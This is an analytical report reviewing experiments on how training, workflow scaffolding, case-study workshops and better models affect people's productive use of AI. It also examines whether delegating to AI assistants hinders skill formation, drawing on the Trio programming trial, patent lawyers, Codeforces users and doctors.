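Anand and Idan recommend that companies give staff 60 to 90 minutes of training in writing prompts and checking answers. They write that this can raise the performance of the weakest users, but nobody in their experiment received such training.

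### A fixed procedure and a "thought partner"

Companies can also tell employees how to work with AI instead of leaving them to work it out themselves. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tried this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers all work for Microsoft, and every participant used its assistant, Copilot.

The employees worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript.

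An AI model graded the plans. Pairs who worked as they liked averaged 15.6 points out of 22, and pairs who followed the procedure averaged 10.7. The procedure also stopped many pairs from finishing. Of the pairs who followed it, 27% produced no plan, compared with 4% of the others.

Part of the gap in quality comes from the grading, because the AI grader favoured long documents. Pairs who chose their own way of working wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for pairs who followed the procedure. Taking length into account reduces the gap from about 5 points to 3.3. Farach and colleagues also ran the procedure in the afternoon and the free version in the morning, so tired participants or a slower network could have contributed. They calculate that time of day could explain the whole difference only if its effect were almost three times the largest found in earlier research.

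Many pairs didn't follow the procedure. Of 165 people who answered questions about it, 77 couldn't meet their partner online, and only 37 used Copilot together as planned. Even those who did scored well below the pairs who worked freely. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that this procedure did harm on that day, but it doesn't show that every shared procedure would. The treatment pairs had only half an hour to learn a new way of working and write a plan, so they may also have still been learning the method when time ran out.

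Later the same day, everyone worked alone this time, writing a response to three concerns about AI, such as job losses. Before this task, the morning group learned about Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts. The afternoon group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", like a clever intern who needs background and feedback, and practised refining requests over several rounds.

The average scores were 18.1 out of 20 for the afternoon group and 17.3 for the morning group, a difference that chance could easily produce. But 68% of all documents got full marks, which left little room for higher scores. Farach and colleagues also compared the share of documents with full marks, which was 77% for the afternoon group and 62% for the morning group.

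The researchers chose that measure after seeing the scores, and it leaves out everyone who handed in nothing, which was 55% of the thought-partner group, trained in the afternoon, and 37% of the other group, trained in the morning. When everyone assigned to each kind of training is counted, 67 of 194 people in the thought-partner group produced a document with full marks, compared with 76 of 194 in the other, so the thought-partner group no longer has an advantage. This count isn't a fair test either, because some of the missing people had gone home, but it shows that the 77% figure is weak evidence for thought-partner training. Since both groups had some training, the experiment also can't tell us whether either kind is better than none.

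### Showing start-ups where others use AI

People may write excellent prompts and still use AI for the wrong things. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding where AI is valuable in a company's work. They studied it in 515 young companies in an online programme run by the business school INSEAD.

All the companies received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* puts the training at three hours a week and the credits at about $25,000 per company.

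The difference between the groups was the content of another weekly workshop, which lasted an hour. The control group studied ordinary business topics, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test an idea. The treatment group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after. One of these companies, FazeShift, handles customers' unpaid invoices. The usual process has eight steps, and a clerk moves information between a spreadsheet, an accounting program, a bank's website and email. FazeShift had AI carry out the whole process and left people only the cases the AI couldn't resolve.

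Nielsen uses simple arithmetic to show why this might matter. If a process has ten equally long steps and AI doubles the speed of one, the whole process takes only 5% less time. A company that adds AI to single steps resembles the factory owners who used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that, by the end of the experiment, companies in the treatment group had found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, compared with 6.1 in the control group. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages. The treatment group's extra uses were mostly in developing products, planning strategy and running the business. The treatment group also completed 12% more tasks, was 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

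The revenue figure needs the most caution, because a few big successes can raise an average a great deal, and Kim, Kim and Koning found that the gains were largest among the top 10% of companies. If 100 start-ups earn $10,000 each and two of them then earn another $450,000 each, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its earlier level, although the other 98 have gained nothing.

Kim, Kim and Koning planned for this in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), which they registered as the programme began. They said they would cap the highest financial figures to limit the influence of extreme cases, and they made revenue a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes are the number of AI uses, an index of the company's progress, and whether it is still operating six months later. The higher number of uses is therefore firmer evidence than the revenue, though companies reported their own uses,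 and the workshops had encouraged one group to look for them.

The case studies may have taught lessons about business as well as AI. Companies in the treatment group wanted 39.5% less outside investment than those in the control group. One of the four case studies Nielsen describes was about Ranger, which delayed its need for investors by selling software testing as a manual service before automating it. Founders could have copied that approach without using more AI.

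The experiment supports the idea that finding uses for the tools is a real obstacle, but it can't show whether operating them is one too, because both groups had hours of technical training every week. Without that training, the case studies might have been useless to founders who couldn't build what they saw. According to Nielsen, though, the gains weren't limited to founders with technical backgrounds, which suggests that the shared training was enough for many people to act on the examples.

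The companies were also small, with a typical team of four. A founder can reorganise a team of that size in a week, but an employee at a large firm may see where AI would help and have no authority to change the process. Buteau adds that ten weeks is too short to tell whether the gains will last.

### Whether better models make training unnecessary

Training may not be worthwhile, because better models will require less skill from their users. Users have less to learn when a model can interpret a vague request, prompt them for missing details and check its own work. A course on this year's assistant may be a waste of time if next year's works well for everyone, whatever their skill.

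Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, put a version of this argument into mathematics. For a task with a best possible result, they write the quality of a person's work as

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capability, s the user's skill in prompting, and x the effort they put into their prompts. A quality of 1 is perfect. If each unit of effort costs k, a person who chooses the most worthwhile amount of effort achieves

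Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

Suppose k is 0.04, and s is 0.8 for a skilled user and 0.4 for a novice. With a model whose θ is 0.4, the skilled user reaches 87.5% of perfect quality and the novice 75%. With a better model whose θ is 0.8, they reach about 94% and 87.5%. The gap between them halves, and the novice now does as well as the skilled user did with the first model.

But the novice still falls short of perfection by twice as much as the skilled user, as before. The better model has made most of the skill unnecessary where small faults are harmless, although the skill still halves the work of fixing faults where each one is hard to correct.

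### How much of an upgrade depends on the user

Jahani and colleagues also measured how much people gain from a better model if they don't change the way they use it. They gave 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible by writing prompts for an image generator. Each person had up to 25 minutes and wrote at least ten prompts. People were randomly assigned to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, and didn't know which one they had.

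A program scored how similar each result was to the target. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, a small but clear difference. Their prompts were 24% longer, with just as large a share of descriptive words, and they were more likely to build on their previous prompt.

The DALL-E 3 group had two advantages, a better model and prompts written by people who had seen what that model could do. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. The words were the same, so any improvement had to come from the model. They also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2. The table shows the scores relative to people who used DALL-E 2.

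| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Changing only the model (along the top row) gives a gain of 0.0084, about half of the total, and then changing only the prompts (down the right-hand column) gives the other half. Someone who switched to DALL-E 3 but kept writing prompts for DALL-E 2 would therefore get about half of the possible improvement.

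The answer changes if you take the steps in the other order. Changing the prompts first, on DALL-E 2, adds only 0.0020, which is indistinguishable from zero. Changing the model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Both orders are valid. The longer prompts had almost no value until a model could follow them, so much of the gain comes from the combination and can't be divided between user and model. Jahani and colleagues therefore call prompt adaptation a "complement" to better models.

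In a second experiment, 1,857 people designed logos, for example one for a brewery that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote longer prompts, but this time the prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain, which could be due to chance, and the model for about 93%. An AI model judged the logos, and human judges often disagreed with each other about which were better, so it's hard to say what a good prompt would have added.

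Together, the results only partly support the view that better models make skill unnecessary. People can wait for a better model and lose little when almost any attractive result will do, but when the result has to match something specific, they get only half the benefit of the better model if they keep working as before. Most of the work in this report is of the second kind, since a program has to do what its user needs and a consultant's recommendation has to be right. However, the results come from two image generators that are now well out of date, and nobody has repeated the replay with a coding agent.

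In both experiments, better models narrowed the differences between results, improving the worst at least twice as much as the best. In METR's pilot with Anthropic's models, everyone could adapt to the model they had, so the pilot can't show how much of the speedup came from changes in their prompts.

Software could also adapt people's prompts for them. A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts without their knowledge. In the copying task, this removed 58% of the gain from the better model, because GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture. In the logo task, it made no clear difference.

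GPT-4 had only the prompt, so it had to guess what the person wanted. An assistant that can compare its attempts with the target should do much better, and current agents can do this when someone gives them a test to pass. The user then has less to learn about wording, but still has to know what they want and give the agent a way to check its work against that.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the need for training, since participants adapted to DALL-E 3 without a course, by trying things and seeing the results at once. Users have much less to learn from when an agent works for an hour and makes a mistake nobody notices, so they may not adapt to agents as quickly.

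### Which kinds of training have support

Tips on writing prompts have the weakest support, though they are probably the easiest kind of training to provide. The prompt-writing overview given to BCG's consultants improved their work slightly on tasks that suited AI and may have made it worse on the one that didn't. Specific wording also goes out of date, as old prompts did with DALL-E 3.

The evidence is strongest for examples from other companies, because the start-up experiment was large and the case studies changed what companies did. But every case study also included advice to reorganise work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the advice. A lecture about FazeShift might not help employees elsewhere, because the founders heard a new example each week and could try the idea on their own business straight away, which also gave them practice on real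 work. The Gap employees had to follow a new procedure immediately, on a task someone else had chosen, and it went badly. A company that wants to change how its staff work with AI would be safer showing them several ways of doing it and letting them choose than imposing one.

Most experienced users recommend practicing on one's own tasks, but this kind of training has the least experimental evidence. No trial has tested Mitchell Hashimoto's method of doing everything twice. The image experiment shows that practice with quick feedback can work, but it lasted under half an hour and used tasks the researchers had set.

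A trial at a large technology company may help answer this question. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) describes how the company randomly gave some sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including an assistant that listens to calls and suggests what to say. The others worked without the tools for several quarters in 2024 and 2025. Bloom and Moore want to know whether any gains come from workers improving or from less productive ones leaving. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026, and its registration lists no results.

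The company then gave the tools to everyone, which could allow the most useful comparison. Both groups now had the same AI, but the early group, chosen at random, had several quarters more practice. If the early group still did better a month after the others started, and the gap then closed, that would be strong evidence of a learning curve. The researchers would have to account for people who had left in the meantime. Bloom and Moore list "subsequent learning" among the outcomes they will study, but they don't say whether they will make this comparison.

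## What people fail to learn when they delegate: an experiment with a new programming library

Most of the training trials measured how well people worked with AI, not what they could do afterwards without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested that unaided ability in a randomised controlled trial at Anthropic. They gave programmers a library they had never used (ready-made code to build into their own programs), let half of them use AI, and then gave all of them a quiz without it.

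### Learning Trio with and without AI

The library was Trio, which helps programs written in Python do several things at once. The 52 participants had used Python at least weekly for over a year and had tried AI assistants before. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for seven years or longer.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run and fetching records without crashing when one is missing. They all had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and said that a quiz would follow.

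The quiz had 14 questions on finding bugs, working out what code does and explaining Trio's concepts. It had no code-writing questions, because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI model.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Typical number of errors met | 1 | 3 |
| Average quiz score | 50% | 65 to 67% |

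Chance could easily produce a difference of two minutes. The published figures are consistent with AI saving people up to seven minutes or slowing them by up to three. The trial probably understates the saving, though, because four people without AI hadn't finished when their 35 minutes ran out. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI clearly saved time, but those without it struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial.

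The loss of learning is better established. The paper reports it as 17%, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%. With so few participants, the true gap could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, notes that people treated the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The trial gives no evidence that AI makes them slower.

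AI users trailed the others most on questions about finding faults and least on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but they plausibly suggest that it arose because people without AI ran into more errors, including ones caused by misunderstanding how Trio works, and had to fix them alone. So the quiz partly tested something that only one group had practised. The gap still matters, because people also have to find faults in code that an AI model writes.

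Participants seem to have noticed some of this. Those with AI said they had learned less, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to Trio.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had worked.

| What they did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
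| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the top three rows all used the assistant to understand Trio as well as to finish the tasks. They averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while those in the bottom three rows averaged 33%.

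On average, the three groups that understood the most took no longer than the three that understood the least (about 23 minutes compared with 24). Time alone didn't bring understanding, since the slowest group learned least, and people who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it. But the four people who delegated everything finished first, so they would have seemed the most skilled users of AI if the trial had measured only time.

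Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who got the assistant, but participants chose how to use it. A programmer who already half understood this kind of code could ask only about concepts, while one who was lost might paste in one error message after another. Their scores would then differ because of what they knew beforehand. The groups are also tiny, and Shen and Tamkin divided them into high and low by quiz score, so some of the contrast comes from the sorting. Anthropic says this part of the study doesn't establish cause and effect.

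A fairer test would randomise the kind of help people get. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues that did this in high school mathematics. Access to ordinary ChatGPT raised students' grades in practice by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss in exams. This makes it more likely that how people use AI affects what they learn. But the hint version withheld the answers from students, whereas the programmers could have had a full solution at any time.

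AI can sometimes help people learn. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI improved more, with less effort, than people who practised alone. People who only saw a letter written by AI did just as well. Readers may be able to see most of what makes a letter good from the letter itself, but a working program doesn't show them the mistakes its author avoided.

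### Why tool skill needs underlying skill

Delegating well includes knowing how closely to check the result, and people can only check what they understand. If an agent had written all of the choir treasurer's programs, she might not think to ask about blank due dates.

A lack of underlying skill also makes it harder to learn about the tool, because users learn an agent's weaknesses only from the failures they notice. Suppose an agent fails three times in ten. An expert who notices every failure will estimate its success rate at 70%, while someone who notices only a third of them will estimate 90%. By the break-even rule, a ten-minute task that takes eight minutes to brief and check is worth delegating only if the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. The expert will therefore do the task by hand, while the other person will delegate it and become more confident each time.

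So a person can get quicker at writing requests and running agents while their judgement stays poor, and the mistakes they miss may take hours to fix. Hashimoto avoided this problem in his exercise because he had already solved each task by hand.

The conflict is more serious for some people than for others, depending on what they already know. The evidence differs for each of three cases: a novice may never acquire a skill, an expert may lose one, and another expert may delegate only work they mastered long ago.

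### Novices who may never form the skill

Shen and Tamkin's participants were new to Trio, but only four had been coding for three years or less, so the trial can't show what happens to people who are new to programming.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) compared junior and senior patent lawyers over a much longer period of three months. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI drafting assistant. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part and 91 completed everything. Independent lawyers graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. AI raised the drafts' quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

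At the end of the study in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, lawyers from both groups corrected a draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had worked with AI for three months did better than those who hadn't. Juniors who had worked with AI did no better on average, but more of them scored well and more scored badly. Some juniors may have learned from using AI, while others may have let it do the work they would have learned from.

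That result is uncertain. A summary on a Korean programming forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the seniors' advantage as 0.45 standard deviations and says that only 24 juniors, defined as lawyers with under seven years' experience, took the final test, seven of whom had worked without AI. With so few people, chance could shift the difference between juniors who had used AI and those who hadn't by about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors might have gained as much as the seniors, or lost as much. Google also paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

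Results for other learners are mixed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They improved less where AI had replaced their own reasoning. But in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes students who used AI early on to bring legal materials together and later did better when working without it. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the students' tasks were more structured than much legal work.

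### Programmers who could delegate their practice

Yao's own study covers years instead of minutes. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and compete in rated contests. They can have AI solve the practice problems.

Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it. Someone who submits solutions written by AI should succeed on the first attempt more often, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these signs into a score and compared it with how users' ratings changed after ChatGPT came out.

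For most users, a higher score was associated with slower progress. Users who scored one standard deviation higher tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300. Among users who had also reached one of two elite contests, the score had no clear relation to progress.

The ratings may partly reflect help from AI, because Codeforces had no rule against AI in its contests until September 2024 and still can't enforce one. The final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest is a better test of unaided skill, because teams of three compete under supervision and without AI. Among finalists who had started competing after June 2021, when AI coding tools first appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern were on teams that did slightly better. A typical difference in the size of that shift was associated with about 0.1 more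 problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. This result is based on 67 people and could be due to chance.

Yao suggests that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI eliminate the first group. This would be a selection effect, and wouldn't mean that AI had improved the finalists.

The study's main weakness is that its score may not measure AI use at all. Practice habits didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, and the difference between older and newer users was largest on problems that AI handled badly. The contrast between elite and ordinary users also depends on who is included. When Yao added people who practised less often, a higher score was associated with slower progress in the elite group too. The study is consistent with the idea that delegating practice slows learning, but Shen and Tamkin's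 small trial is better evidence for it.

### Experts who may lose a skill

Some worrying figures on experts come from medicine. Yao cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After AI was introduced for this, the share of procedures done without it in which the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared results before and after, so changes in the patients or the workload could also explain the drop.

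Yao also describes an accounting firm where staff relied on automated software and lost expertise in tasks they were still responsible for. In a call centre study, by contrast, workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster when it broke down than they had before they got it, perhaps because they remembered its suggestions.

None of these studies covers programmers who work with agents, so Nate Rush's suggestion that long use of AI might leave programmers slower without it is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

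### Hashimoto's reply

Hashimoto answered Shen and Tamkin's paper in his essay. He says that when he gives an agent a task and works on something else by hand, he gives up learning from the first but keeps learning from the second.

The power law of practice shows why this makes sense for him. Suppose each doubling of practice cuts the time for a task by 20%. Someone who delegates the next 100 tasks of a kind misses a further cut of about 3% if they have already done 1,000, but about 65% if they have done only four. The formula leaves out forgetting, so it doesn't measure how much existing skill an expert might lose.

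Hashimoto's reply therefore holds for people who already know the work they delegate and still do plenty of related work by hand. The closest experimental support comes from the senior patent lawyers, who used AI in a field they knew well and whose unaided judgement improved. But nobody told them to delegate only familiar work, so the trial didn't test that rule.

This is much less true for beginners. Hashimoto hands over tasks that an agent will almost certainly get right, and in many projects those are the tasks a junior programmer would learn from. He says he is deeply worried about juniors who lack a strong grasp of fundamentals. Their seniors' choices can affect them too. Yao recalls that when surgeons began operating through robots, the expert at the controls needed trainees less, and the trainees lost their usual way of learning.

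Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and found that AI was helping them succeed at tasks beyond their normal expertise. On those tasks, though, even experts are in the same position as the programmers who were new to Trio.

### How far the result applies

Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, and the quiz came right after the tasks. A month later, people who had learned Trio by hand might have forgotten most of it. Participants also earned a flat $150 regardless of how much they learned. A programmer who needed Trio every week would have more reason to read the explanations and more chances to catch up.

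The assistant was a chatbot, so people still had to decide what to ask and put the answers into their programs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they need less from the user. That seems likely, since an agent also encounters and fixes the errors that people apparently learned the most from. But they didn't test this, and someone who uses the time saved as Hashimoto does may learn something else.

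Records of AI use can't fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that these records reveal much more about how people use the skills they have than about whether they are forming new ones. The paper doesn't treat current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

Better models could also make the missing skill less important. Suppose a programmer who knows Trio catches four in five of an agent's mistakes and one who doesn't catches two in five. If the agent gets 20 tasks in 100 wrong, the first programmer misses 4 mistakes and the second misses 12. If it gets only one in 100 wrong, the difference between them falls from 8 missed mistakes per 100 tasks to 0.4. Not knowing Trio would then matter about as little as not being able to read machine code, which few programmers need to do. But people also give better models longer and harder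 tasks, on which the models fail more often, and on those tasks the programmer who can find the mistakes keeps most of the advantage.
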